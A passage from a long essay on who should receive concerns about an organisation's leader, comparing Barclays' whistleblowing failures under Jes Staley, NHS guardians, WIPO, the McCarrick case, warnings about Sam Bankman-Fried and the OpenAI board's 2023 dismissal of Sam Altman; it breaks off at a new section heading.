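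The champion must ensure and oversee the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of the firm's whistleblowing policies, including those that protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The firm should give the champion enough authority, independence and information to do this, and access to independent legal advice. The board must receive a report at least once a year on how well the arrangements work.

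The whistleblowers' champion answers for the system but need not handle cases day to day, and may never read a complaint. Most respondents to the FCA's 2015 consultation on the rules favoured the post, but a sizeable minority thought it unnecessary because they thought existing oversight was enough. Many respondents also thought some of the proposed tasks unsuitable for a non-executive director, and the FCA narrowed the role.

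Since September 2016, the rules have allowed anyone to be a whistleblower, including a customer or shareholder. A "reportable concern" includes a breach of the firm's own policies, as well as behaviour likely to harm its reputation or financial well-being. A well-founded doubt about a chief executive's candour could qualify on the second of these grounds, but under the EU Directive it would have to concern a breach of law.

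The FCA's brief guidance on conflicts of interest is that firms "will have to consider" how to manage them. The FCA does not specify who should receive a report about the chief executive or the champion.

### Barclays and the hunt for a letter writer

Barclays had to appoint a whistleblowers' champion by 7 March 2016. That June, someone wrote to the bank's board about a matter involving Jes Staley, who had been chief executive for six months (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2018).

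A director received the letter on 21 June. The writer used the name "John Q. Public" and claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The letter raised concerns of a personal nature about an executive Barclays had recently hired, and questioned how the bank had hired him and how Staley had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. The bank's compliance department received the letter the same day and opened a whistleblowing case. By 23 June Staley had a copy, and two senior colleagues asked him to address the board about it. He told the directors that the issues were old and that the hiring decision had not been his. He also emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank.

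On 24 June a second letter raising similar concerns arrived in New York, from people who described themselves as Barclays employees. Staley recognised that the bank's whistleblowing policy might protect them and made no attempt to identify them. But on 28 June he asked the bank's security department to find out who had written the first letter.

The next day the heads of compliance, legal and human resources advised Staley to stop. He agreed, and the security department stood down. On 8 July compliance told him by phone that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify the author in this case. Staley took the call to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. He did not check, and on 11 July he told security he had clearance to resume.

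A Barclays employee in the United States then used outside contacts to learn when and where the letter's postage was bought and how much it cost. Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, reports the New York regulator's finding that these contacts included a postal inspector, who was told that the letter was "a threat to the bank". Security tried and failed to get video of the purchase, and told Staley on 3 August that it could not identify the author. Staley asked whether there was any way to reply to the letter writer, but there was none.

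The heads of compliance, legal and human resources had stopped Staley for twelve days. Nobody made a record of the meeting at which they advised him (Cooley and Robinson, 2019, *New York Issues Whistleblower Guidance to All DFS-Regulated Institutions*). The head of the whistleblowing team had also told the security chief to do nothing further without compliance's express approval, according to Hamblin. A call to compliance would have shown that Staley did not have that approval.

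Staley's chief of staff had attended the June meeting and knew that the bank was treating the letters as formal complaints. KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case* reports that the New York regulator was surprised that the chief of staff did not object when Staley resumed the search. The regulator accepted that the board had to ask Staley about the letter, but criticised the directors for not keeping him out of the investigation afterwards. The directors learned of the search in January 2017, when someone blew the whistle on Staley. They then commissioned an independent inquiry, and Barclays reported the matter to its regulators.

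The champion appears in the FCA's chronology only in the title of the Whistleblowers' Champion Monthly Report. The whistleblowing team sent the June edition to Staley, the chief executive, on 5 July. It listed the two letters as linked cases, and so gave him information about the handling of a complaint that partly concerned him. A conflict-of-interest rule needs to cover routine circulation lists as well as the original complaint.

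### The penalties and Staley's defence

In May 2018 the FCA fined Staley £321,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined him a further £321,230 (*Final Notice*, 2018). Each penalty was 10% of his relevant annual income, less a 30% discount for settling early. The regulators' joint announcement, published by the Bank of England, described the case as their first under the Senior Managers Regime. The regulators concluded that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity. Barclays also clawed back £500,000 of his bonus, according to Hamblin.

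Staley apologised. Jones (2018), in *FCA fines Barclays CEO £642,430 over whistleblowing conduct*, reports that Staley said he was trying to protect a colleague, and IBTimes UK's *Barclays CEO Jes Staley's hunt for whistleblower costs him £642,000* reports that he called his conduct an honest mistake. He had believed that the whistleblower was a malicious outsider who wanted to damage the new executive and make it harder for Barclays to recruit senior people.

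The facts partly support this defence. The bank's policy at the time covered only employees, as Staley understood, and whoever wrote the first letter claimed to be a shareholder. Compliance investigated the allegations in both letters and found them unsubstantiated. But the FCA's case did not depend on the allegations being true. Staley was a subject of the complaint and a witness to some of the facts, and he believed that some of the older allegations about his colleague were accurate. He also thought the same people had probably written both letters, so trying to identify who wrote the first one risked exposing employees whom he knew the policy might protect.

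Nicky Morgan, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury committee, said that Staley had failed to set an example to staff. Firstpost's *Barclays CEO fined 1.5 million for trying to unmask whistleblower* adds that members of Parliament planned to ask the FCA why it had not imposed a harsher sanction. The regulators did not find him unfit to remain chief executive. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) bans him from senior posts in the industry over his approval of a different letter. He challenged that ban unsuccessfully before a tribunal.

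Until the end of 2020, the regulators also required Barclays to report every year on whistleblowing cases about its senior managers and on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and required its champions to attest personally each year that the system was sound. This gave the champions a strong reason to look at individual cases, which the ordinary rules had not required.

In December 2018 New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays $15 million. According to Cooley and Robinson, the department found that the bank's procedures were generally suitable but had a gap for complaints about senior management that were received by senior management or the board. Barclays then adopted procedures to avoid escalating a complaint to the person it concerns and to recognise whistleblowing that arrives outside the usual channels. KYC360 adds that the bank had exempted its directors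 and most senior managers from whistleblowing training, although they were the most likely to receive such complaints.

### Guardians in England and champions in Scotland

English hospitals put the recipient much closer to staff. After Robert Francis's 2015 review of how the National Health Service (NHS) treated people who raised concerns, NHS trusts appointed Freedom to Speak Up guardians. A guardian listens to staff, passes each concern to someone who can deal with it and checks that an answer comes back, but does not investigate. Guardians are usually employees who report to the chief executive, with access to the chair and to a non-executive director responsible for speaking up. When a concern is about the chief executive, the guardian therefore has to bypass their own manager.

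A National Guardian's Office trained and supported the local guardians. In July 2025 Penny Dash's review of the bodies responsible for patient safety recommended abolishing the office and moving its functions elsewhere, and the government accepted this. The decision left the local guardians in place. But an independent national body is most useful to a guardian whose own chief executive is obstructive, so losing the office matters more for concerns about leaders than for most others.

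Scotland has had binding National Whistleblowing Standards since April 2021, and an outside regulator, the Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO), can investigate how an organisation handled a concern. According to INWO's *FAQs*, staff can go to any manager or to a "confidential contact", a trained colleague who explains the options and can log the concern. The organisation should respond within 5 working days at the first stage and 20 at the second, with extensions for good reason. INWO normally expects staff to use the internal procedure first.

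Each Scottish health board also has a whistleblowing champion, a non-executive director who can go directly to government ministers. The regulator advises champions to try the chair first unless there is a reason not to. This is an advantage over the English and banking models, since ministers appoint the chair and can hold the whole board to account. However, champions, chairs and other non-executive directors cannot use the Standards themselves, and what they report does not count as a protected disclosure under British whistleblowing law, so a champion who takes a concern about the chair to a minister has less formal protection than an employee who raised it.

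Watson (2025), in *Whistleblowing Standards Quarter 1 Report (2025/26)*, reports one new formal case in three months at NHS Shetland, a small health board. The board had lost two confidential contacts during the previous year, for personal reasons and because of workload, and was training one replacement. In the 2025 staff survey, confidence that people could raise concerns safely scored 80 and confidence that somebody would follow them up scored 73, both slightly lower than in 2023. Only 56% of staff completed the survey, but managers visiting wards also heard growing concern about a lack of feedback.

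The regulator also upheld a complaint against the board. A charity worker on contract to NHS Shetland had raised concerns, but the board decided that the worker was not eligible to use the Standards. It commissioned an outside investigation after an NHS employee reported the same issues. The regulator ruled that the charity worker was eligible and that the board had not clearly explained why it decided otherwise.

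### Decisions to settle before a complaint arrives

In its guidance on concerns about senior leaders, INWO asks health bodies to imagine receiving one today. They should know who would receive it and make the first decisions, who would investigate, who would look for an outside investigator and where, and how they would support the whistleblower. The investigator must be able to get information from everyone, including the leader, and whoever signs off the investigation needs the authority to act on its findings.

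The regulator leaves the answers to each organisation. The table gives one workable set for a Scottish health board, using existing routes.

| Decision | Concern about the chief executive | Concern about the chair | Concern about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The chair | The whistleblowing champion | The champion, who tells ministers at once |
| Who appoints an outside investigator | The chair, from a list agreed in advance | The Scottish Government | The Scottish Government |
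| Who acts on the findings | The chair and non-executive directors | Ministers | Ministers for the chair, and the other non-executive directors for the chief executive |
| Who supports the whistleblower | A confidential contact outside the chief executive's office | Any confidential contact | A confidential contact at another health board |

A board that starts looking for an investigator after a complaint arrives will probably ask its own legal or human resources department for names, and those departments work for the chief executive. The board can avoid this by agreeing a list of investigators in advance.

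A concern about both the chair and the chief executive is the hardest to plan for, because each would normally handle a complaint about the other. Another question in the guidance is whether all senior managers and confidential contacts know the arrangements. If only the chair and chief executive know them, the arrangements are of little use when the concern is about both.

### UN agencies and the complaint about Francis Gurry

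Many UN agencies employed professional investigators, but the investigators reported to the agency's head. The Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects organisations across the UN system, examined this weakness in a 2018 review of whistleblower policies and a 2020 review of investigations.

In 2018 the inspectors recommended that member states, through each agency's governing body, specify by 2020 how to report and investigate allegations against the agency's head, for example through an independent oversight committee. The 2020 review again called for formal procedures, by the end of 2021. It also recommended that internal oversight chiefs be able to open investigations without the head's approval, and that governing bodies have a say in appointing and dismissing these chiefs.

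In April 2014 James Pooley, a deputy director general of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, accused its director general, Francis Gurry, of misconduct. He sent his report to the chair of WIPO's General Assembly, in which the member states meet. Pooley alleged that Gurry had been involved in secretly taking DNA from staff to identify the author of anonymous letters about Gurry, and that Gurry had steered a contract to a company run by an acquaintance. Gurry denied the allegations.

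WIPO's own investigators worked for Gurry, so they could not credibly settle the matter. In May 2014 the member states reappointed him for a second term with the complaint unresolved. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services, an investigative body outside WIPO, took the case in 2015 and reported in February 2016, nearly two years after the complaint. It did not find enough evidence that Gurry was involved in taking the DNA. It found that his conduct over the contract fell short of the standards expected of WIPO staff, and recommended that the chair of the General Assembly consider action.

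The full report remained confidential. In October 2016, thirty months after Pooley's complaint, the member states closed the case without disciplining Gurry, and he served until his term ended in 2020. Using an independent investigator had solved only part of the problem, because the findings went to governments that had recently reappointed Gurry and had no agreed procedure for deciding what to do with them.

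WIPO did adopt the main reform. Under its revised oversight charter, allegations against the director general go to the chairs of its governing bodies, and its independent oversight committee helps decide how to proceed. The Joint Inspection Unit cannot impose its recommendations on other agencies. Until an agency's governing body adopts them, staff may still have to work out where to report concerns about its head, as Pooley did.

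### Independence and expertise seldom come together

| Recipient | Independence from the chief executive | Expertise | Access to the board | Power to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior independent director | Strong, unless they hope to become chair | Business and governance | A member | Only through the board |
| Bank whistleblowers' champion | Strong if a non-executive director | Oversight, with access to legal advice | Usually a member | Oversees the system and need not handle cases |
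| Guardian in England | Weak, since they are usually an employee | Hearing and supporting staff | Through the chair or a non-executive director | None |
| Champion in Scotland | Strong, with a direct line to ministers | Oversight | A member | None, but an outside regulator can investigate |
| UN agency's internal investigators | Weak where they report to the head | Professional investigation | Varies between agencies | Strong, unless they need the head's approval |

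In most of these models, the people independent enough to confront a chief executive are not investigators, and the people who handle cases work for the chief executive. The Catholic rule for reports about bishops involves a similar trade-off, since it relies on a senior bishop who knows the institution well but belongs to it. An audit committee that controls its own hotline comes closer to being both independent and able to investigate, but its legal remit mainly covers accounting.

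Barclays had a whistleblowing team that knew how to handle an anonymous letter and a board with the authority to order Staley to keep away from it. A rule requiring the team to call the champion the same day about any complaint involving a senior manager would have linked the two. The champion could then have given Staley the order in writing and told the security chief not to take instructions from him about the letter.

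Relying on a part-time director as whistleblowers' champion does not help much unless the director can see the original complaint. The FCA describes the entry in Barclays' June report as a brief reference to an anonymous letter about an employee's past behaviour. A champion who read only that entry would not have known that the letter also concerned the chief executive.

Naming a recipient can also make everyone else feel less responsible. Once a company has a champion, a finance director may decide that raising doubts about the chief executive is somebody else's job. The minority who told the FCA in 2015 that existing oversight was enough may have been partly right, since every director already had a duty to pay attention.

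But before 2016 banks had that general duty without a whistleblowing champion, and the parliamentary commission still thought whistleblowing needed new rules. A better answer is to require everyone else to pass on the concerns they hear. Scottish staff can tell any manager, and Barclays now recognises concerns raised outside its official channels. One person can still be responsible for following up, but they need a deputy because people sometimes give up the role, as happened in Shetland.

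## Warnings that many people had heard and nobody was charged with handling

Barclays and WIPO both had staff whose job was to handle complaints, even if they struggled with a complaint about the person in charge. The Catholic Church, by contrast, had no worldwide procedure before 2019 for receiving and investigating reports about bishops. A bishop answers only to the pope, who has more than 5,000 bishops to supervise.

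Theodore McCarrick became archbishop of Newark in 1986, then moved to Washington and became a cardinal in 2001. According to Catholic News Agency's *A timeline of abuse allegations against deceased former cardinal Theodore McCarrick* (2025), the church found him guilty in 2019 of sexually abusing minors and seminarians and removed him from the priesthood. McCarrick denied the abuse. He died in April 2025 without a criminal trial, after a Massachusetts judge ruled that dementia made him unfit for one.

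The Holy See, the church's central government, spent two years preparing its *Report on the Holy See's Institutional Knowledge and Decision-Making* about McCarrick (2020). Its investigators searched the Vatican's archives and interviewed more than ninety people. Although they were examining their own institution, they produced an unusually full account of how warnings about one leader circulated.

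### Who heard about McCarrick, and what they did

A mother told the investigators that in the mid-1980s she had sent anonymous letters to senior churchmen about McCarrick's behaviour with her sons. The investigators found no copies. In 1992 and 1993, several cardinals, the bishops' conference and the nuncio (the pope's ambassador) received more anonymous letters accusing McCarrick of abusing boys. Cardinal John O'Connor of New York sent one to McCarrick, who replied that he had shared it with friends in the FBI to find out who had written it.

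O'Connor also looked into the complaints because the pope might visit Newark. ACI Africa's *McCarrick Report* says he judged that allegations about McCarrick's conduct with adults would not be a problem for the visit. Nobody had the job of asking the much broader question of whether McCarrick should remain archbishop.

In 1994 the head of an order of nuns told the nuncio, Agostino Cacciavillan, that a priest had described McCarrick behaving inappropriately with seminarians. Cacciavillan talked to the priest and then contacted Cardinal James Hickey of Washington, but McCarrick stayed in his post.

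By October 1999 O'Connor was gravely ill and had changed his mind. He wrote to the new nuncio advising against promoting McCarrick, and summarised the anonymous letters, a priest's account of sexual misconduct, and reports that McCarrick shared beds with young men and with seminarians at a beach house. After receiving the letter, Pope John Paul II had the nuncio question four bishops who had served in New Jersey. They confirmed the bed-sharing but not any sexual misconduct. The Holy See's investigators later concluded that three of the four had given inaccurate or incomplete information.

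McCarrick had meanwhile learned of O'Connor's letter and wrote to the pope's secretary that he had never had sexual relations with anyone. John Paul II believed him and appointed him to Washington. The pope had seen the communist authorities in Poland smear priests with false accusations. His advisers also distrusted the priest who had accused McCarrick, because that priest had himself abused two teenagers.

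The accusation resurfaced under Benedict XVI, and McCarrick retired in 2006. Carlo Maria Viganò, then a Vatican official, wrote memos in 2006 and 2008 suggesting a formal church process. Officials instead asked McCarrick to travel less and keep a low profile, but he ignored them, according to the Daily Herald. In 2012 the Vatican told Viganò, by then nuncio in Washington, to look into another priest's claim. The investigators concluded that Viganò had not taken the required steps. He rejected their report and complained that they had never interviewed him.

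Pope Francis, elected in 2013, had heard that there were old allegations involving McCarrick and adults, but he assumed that John Paul II had examined and rejected them. In June 2017 a man told a compensation programme run for the archdiocese of New York that McCarrick had abused him as a boy. The archdiocese's review board investigated and found the allegation credible, and within twenty months of the man's report McCarrick was no longer a priest.

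### Vos estis lux mundi and bishops who investigate bishops

In May 2019 Pope Francis issued a law naming who handles a report about a bishop. Vatican News' *Pope confirms ‘Vos estis lux mundi’ procedures against abuse* (2023) reports that he made it permanent after nearly four years and extended it to lay leaders of international Catholic associations. Under *Vos estis lux mundi* (2023), every diocese must have a way for the public to report abuse, and priests and members of religious orders must report what they learn. The law covers sexual abuse of minors and vulnerable adults, sexual acts obtained through abuse of authority, and attempts by church leaders to obstruct an inquiry.

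A report about a bishop goes to the responsible Vatican department and to the metropolitan, the archbishop who heads the local group of dioceses. If the report isn't plainly unfounded, the metropolitan asks the Vatican for authority to investigate. During the investigation he sends progress reports, and at the end he sends the evidence and his opinion. The Vatican then decides what to do.

Under the law, a report about the metropolitan goes to the Vatican and to the most senior of the other bishops in his province. An investigator with a conflict of interest must step aside, but he is largely responsible for recognising the conflict himself.

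Because McCarrick was the metropolitan in Newark, a report about him under these rules would have gone to another New Jersey bishop, one of the small group whose answers misled the Vatican in 2000. It would also have gone straight to the Vatican, so that bishop could not have kept it to himself. But the Vatican would still have relied on the bishop for much of the evidence.

Anne Barrett Doyle of BishopAccountability.org, which collects records of abuse cases, has criticised the church law for leaving bishops to police one another. A metropolitan may use lay experts but does not have to. He must tell the police only if the country's law requires it, and the church does not have to publish the result.

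One argument for the law is that an archbishop can get files and testimony from priests who might refuse an outsider. Another is that the pope makes the final decision whoever investigates. In 2020 the American bishops also set up a hotline run by an outside company, so that each report is recorded outside the church before it reaches the metropolitan. In 2021 Michael Hoeppner, bishop of Crookston in Minnesota, resigned at Francis's request after a neighbouring archbishop investigated his handling of abuse claims. Hoeppner had denied pressing a man to withdraw an allegation. The case shows that one bishop's investigation can lead to another's resignation under the law, but a single case is little evidence of how many others end without action.

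### Early warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay launched Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in autumn 2017. Most of its early staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and they planned to give much of the profit away. In April 2018 four executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive. He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees.

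In March 2023 TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that, according to two sources, Bankman-Fried had registered himself as Alameda's sole owner, so there was nobody above him in the company to tell. Four people with knowledge of the discussions said that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to leaders of the movement: Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA); Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund; and Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

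According to these sources, the warnings were that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken full control of the firm despite promising otherwise, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. The executives' planning document for the April confrontation went further, accusing him of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor results. But TIME does not establish that the movement's leaders saw this document.

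None of the people who gave warnings in 2018 and 2019 say they reported a specific crime or foresaw a fraud as large as the one that followed. They could not have described the theft of customers' money from FTX, since Bankman-Fried only started that exchange in spring 2019. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

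Beckstead and MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an ongoing investigation, and Karnofsky did not respond. A year later, in *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) says he heard about the dispute only afterwards. Former staff told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless, bad at managing conflict and unwilling to accept lower returns in exchange for less risk. MacAskill does not mention complaints about honesty. He took the dispute to be about whether the firm was well run, partly because the main investor involved in it reduced his stake but did not withdraw it.

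The two accounts conflict on what MacAskill heard and when. One of Mac Aulay's friends also told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" her in a phone call. MacAskill says he does not remember making a threat, and that when he asked the person concerned, they did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

The trustees of CEA's American charity clearly did have one decision to make, which was whether Bankman-Fried was fit to stay on its board. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that the trustees discussed allegations of unethical business practices and took no action. MacAskill says he asked the investor whether to remove Bankman-Fried and was told there was no need. Bankman-Fried left in mid-2019 as part of what MacAskill describes as a reform of the board.

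Later warnings were scattered too. In a reply to *Personal reflections on FTX*, one commenter recalls telling someone in 2021 about reckless spending at FTX and other worries, but later finding that the person had forgotten most of it. Another had approached CEA's community health team, which deals with problems between people in the movement, but found it short of resources. A third would not have expected that team to judge whether a business was well run.

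### The Mintz investigation and what changed afterwards

Effective Ventures, two charities that housed CEA and about a dozen other projects, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, says his team reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of witnesses. They found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. This is consistent with the later testimony of three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues who pleaded guilty, who said that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

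The published finding is about knowledge of a crime and does not settle whether leaders ignored good reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried. Effective Ventures has not published the details. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from its American board, said that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and promoted him. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, a forum post from July 2024, quotes her call for an outside inquiry with public results. The post also raises the question of who read a message sent to a private group of leaders in July 2022. According to the *New Yorker*, the message warned that someone in government was investigating Bankman-Fried. MacAskill has said he does not recall seeing it.

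In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson (2024) explains why he opposed another inquiry while running the American charity. He argues that witnesses would want confidentiality, but an inquiry could only rebuild trust by publishing what they said. Mintz's investigation and related legal work had already cost more than $750,000. These difficulties are real, but the Holy See also had to balance confidentiality against publication, and it published more than 400 pages, using names such as "Priest 1" for people it wanted to protect. A similar report on effective altruism would probably have been worth the money to a movement whose best-known donor had just been convicted of fraud.

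Effective Ventures changed its own procedures. It named several contacts for whistleblowers, including some less involved in the movement, and created forms for writing anonymously to its boards. It now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept, and gives more weight to judgements of character. In late 2023 it also began turning its projects into independent organisations, so each has to decide which of these changes to keep.

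These contacts are for the charities' own staff, so an employee of a donor's company, as Mac Aulay was, has no obvious right to use them. The list of unwelcome donors comes closest to a solution, because outside information can lead to a decision there. MacAskill now leans towards thinking that CEA should take responsibility for managing the whole movement, so that people would at least know where to start.

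### Experiments on people who assume somebody else will act

Psychologists have a well-tested explanation for why a problem that many people know about can go unreported. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had New York students, each alone in a room, talk over an intercom about personal problems at college. Each student then heard another participant, actually a recording, appear to have a seizure. The researchers varied how many other people each student believed were listening, and the main comparison covered 52 students.

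| People who could hear the seizure | Share who sought help before it ended | Average delay | Chance that at least one person would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| The student and one other | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| The student and four others | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column was calculated, not measured in the experiment, on the assumption that everyone present decides independently and is as likely to act as the students were. The chance that somebody acts barely changes as the group grows, because the larger number of people makes up for each one's reluctance.

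One call is enough to get help for a seizure, but a pattern of dishonesty may become visible only after several reports. If each of the five witnesses in the earlier example speaks up with probability 0.85, the chance of at least three reports is about 97%, compared with about 18% if the probability is 0.31. This kind of reluctance may therefore do more harm when the concern is about character than in an emergency, although nobody should assume that figures from a laboratory seizure apply directly to a boardroom.

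The basic finding has held up. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined 105 effect sizes from studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of other bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten.

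Insiya Hussain and colleagues studied the bystander effect in offices in *The Voice Bystander Effect* (2019), using a survey of employees and managers at a Fortune 500 company and two experiments. People were less willing to raise a problem with a manager when they thought their colleagues knew about it too, because they felt less personally responsible for speaking up. This research is closer to a worried executive's situation than the research on emergencies, but it includes far fewer studies, and ordinary workplace problems are less frightening to report than a chief executive's dishonesty.

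In both cases, however, many witnesses did speak. Those who let matters drop were mostly the people the witnesses had told, and the experiments did not test people who receive warnings. It seems plausible that a cardinal who knows the nuncio has the same letter feels less responsible for it, much as the students did, but that is an inference.

### Other reasons the warnings failed

In the early 1990s, cardinals and nuncios passed around warnings about McCarrick without anyone opening a proper inquiry, partly because nobody was charged with handling them. The lack of a responsible person does not explain his promotion to Washington. By then the concerns had reached John Paul II, the one person with full authority to act on them, and he ordered an inquiry. The inquiry failed because bishops withheld what they knew and the pope trusted McCarrick's denial. According to the Vatican's own summary,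 in the National Catholic Register's *The McCarrick Report*, "those questioned did not always disclose all they knew".

Deference probably did more harm at that stage than any gap in procedure. Three of the bishops were answering questions about a more senior churchman whom they knew well. A person assigned to receive the warnings would have heard the same answers unless he also spoke to the seminarians.

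At least one early Alameda employee kept quiet out of fear. The employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from criticising him, especially if they hoped to work in it. One person who did warn others recalled Bankman-Fried saying, in effect, "I could destroy you." By contrast, another former employee writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that Bankman-Fried did not mind him telling job candidates not to join, and that the writer's own severance agreement did not stop him from criticising the firm.

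Self-interest is harder to measure. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill, a strong reason for MacAskill to think well of him. Bankman-Fried was not yet a billionaire in 2018, but he had already been one of the largest donors to CEA and to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the same group. The money may also have affected former critics, some of whom later advised the fund or accepted its grants. MacAskill takes comfort from this, but people who want a donor's money are poor witnesses to his character.

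McCarrick was a skilled fundraiser who gave cash to church officials for decades. According to Catholic News Agency's *McCarrick Report*, the investigators found that his fundraising weighed heavily in the major decisions about him but did not determine them, and saw no evidence that his gifts had influenced those decisions. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, since few officials would write down that a gift had changed their minds.

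The evidence was also weak in places. The letters about McCarrick were anonymous, and the church received no formal complaint from anyone who said he had abused them as a child until 2017. Bankman-Fried's former staff had predicted that Alameda would fail. When he instead became one of the richest people in the world, several concluded that they had misjudged him. In March 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave FTX a 1.3% chance of defaulting on customers' money within the year.

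### What a named recipient could have done at the time

Someone responsible for concerns about Bankman-Fried in 2018 could have interviewed the four executives separately, asked for their planning document and heard his reply. They could reasonably have concluded that several colleagues had accused him of serious dishonesty and that he had not cleared himself, though they could not have discovered the fraud, which had not yet begun.

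Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of comparable founders go on to commit a major fraud, and that a walkout of this kind is ten times as common among them as among the rest. A founder whose managers walk out then has about a 17% chance of committing one. He is still probably honest, and publicly calling him a fraud would be unfair. But 17% is far too high for a charity to put him on its board, vouch for him or depend on his money without independent checks.

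The recipient would have needed to reopen the file in 2021, when the movement's ties to FTX became much closer. Phoning the former staff again might have been misleading, since some of them had changed their minds. It would have been better to ask whether FTX had a working board, a finance chief and a risk department. MacAskill thinks pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, but knowing how badly FTX was governed would have helped much more. He is probably right, but somebody still had to be responsible for asking, and the warnings were a good reason to ask.

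Robinson doubts that even the new donor checks would have exposed the fraud without expert auditors. But a charity can protect itself without exposing a fraud. If FTX could not name a finance chief, Effective Ventures could have refused the money, or at least waited for grants to arrive before spending them, which some of its projects did not do in 2022.

The threshold for action was low in McCarrick's case too. In 2000 bishops confirmed that he had shared his bed with young men over whom he had authority. That might not have been enough to convict him of a crime, but John Paul II only had to decide whether to promote him, and O'Connor had already advised against it on much the same evidence.

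## OpenAI: how executives' concerns about Sam Altman reached the board

Many people who heard warnings about McCarrick and Bankman-Fried had no clear duty to act on them. At OpenAI, executives took their concerns about the chief executive, Sam Altman, to directors who could dismiss him. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023 and agreed on 21 November to reinstate him.

OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what is known about Sam Altman's dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and accuses the company and Altman of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, gave a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025. He and several others testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in May 2026. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its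 purpose, not whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

### Six directors, three of them executives

A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the whole organisation, including its commercial business. OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" when it announced Altman's dismissal. The nonprofit's directors could therefore remove the chief executive without asking any investor.

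In autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were executives. AI Business' *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman* lists the independent directors as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

The board was awkward to approach with a concern about Altman. Such a concern would normally go to the chair, but the chair, Brockman, ran the company alongside Altman. The three independent directors also lacked a majority, so they could remove Altman only if one of the other executives on the board voted with them.

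Executives also had no obvious formal route for raising concerns. OpenAI's shares were not listed, so the American rule on complaints to audit committees did not apply, and the company did not announce an anonymous hotline for staff until March 2024. An executive with doubts about Altman had to find a director willing to listen, which would have been much harder for a junior engineer. Sutskever testified that he had not had much contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023, even though he sat on the board with them.

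### What the directors had not been told

Toner told the jury in recorded testimony that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, as quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Two years earlier, she had accused Altman more broadly of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and in some cases lying outright to the board, as quoted by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

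The launch of ChatGPT is weak evidence of deceit by itself, because OpenAI released it as a research preview and a chief executive might reasonably fail to foresee how much it would matter. Toner said the board took so long to act because Altman could offer an innocuous-sounding explanation for each episode. The directors had the same difficulty as the hypothetical finance director who notices a pattern of conduct but can't point to a broken rule.

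The episodes involving safety reviews are more serious. OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a board meeting in winter 2022. Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

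Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, according to the same summary. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified under oath that Microsoft deployed the model there through Bing, its search engine, before the safety committee had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Her testimony supports the claim that the release happened without a completed review, but it does not establish when Altman knew or why he did not mention it.

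The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it, but the directors still needed to know about it to judge whether he had a conflict of interest, and he was the person best placed to tell them.

### Earlier notes and complaints

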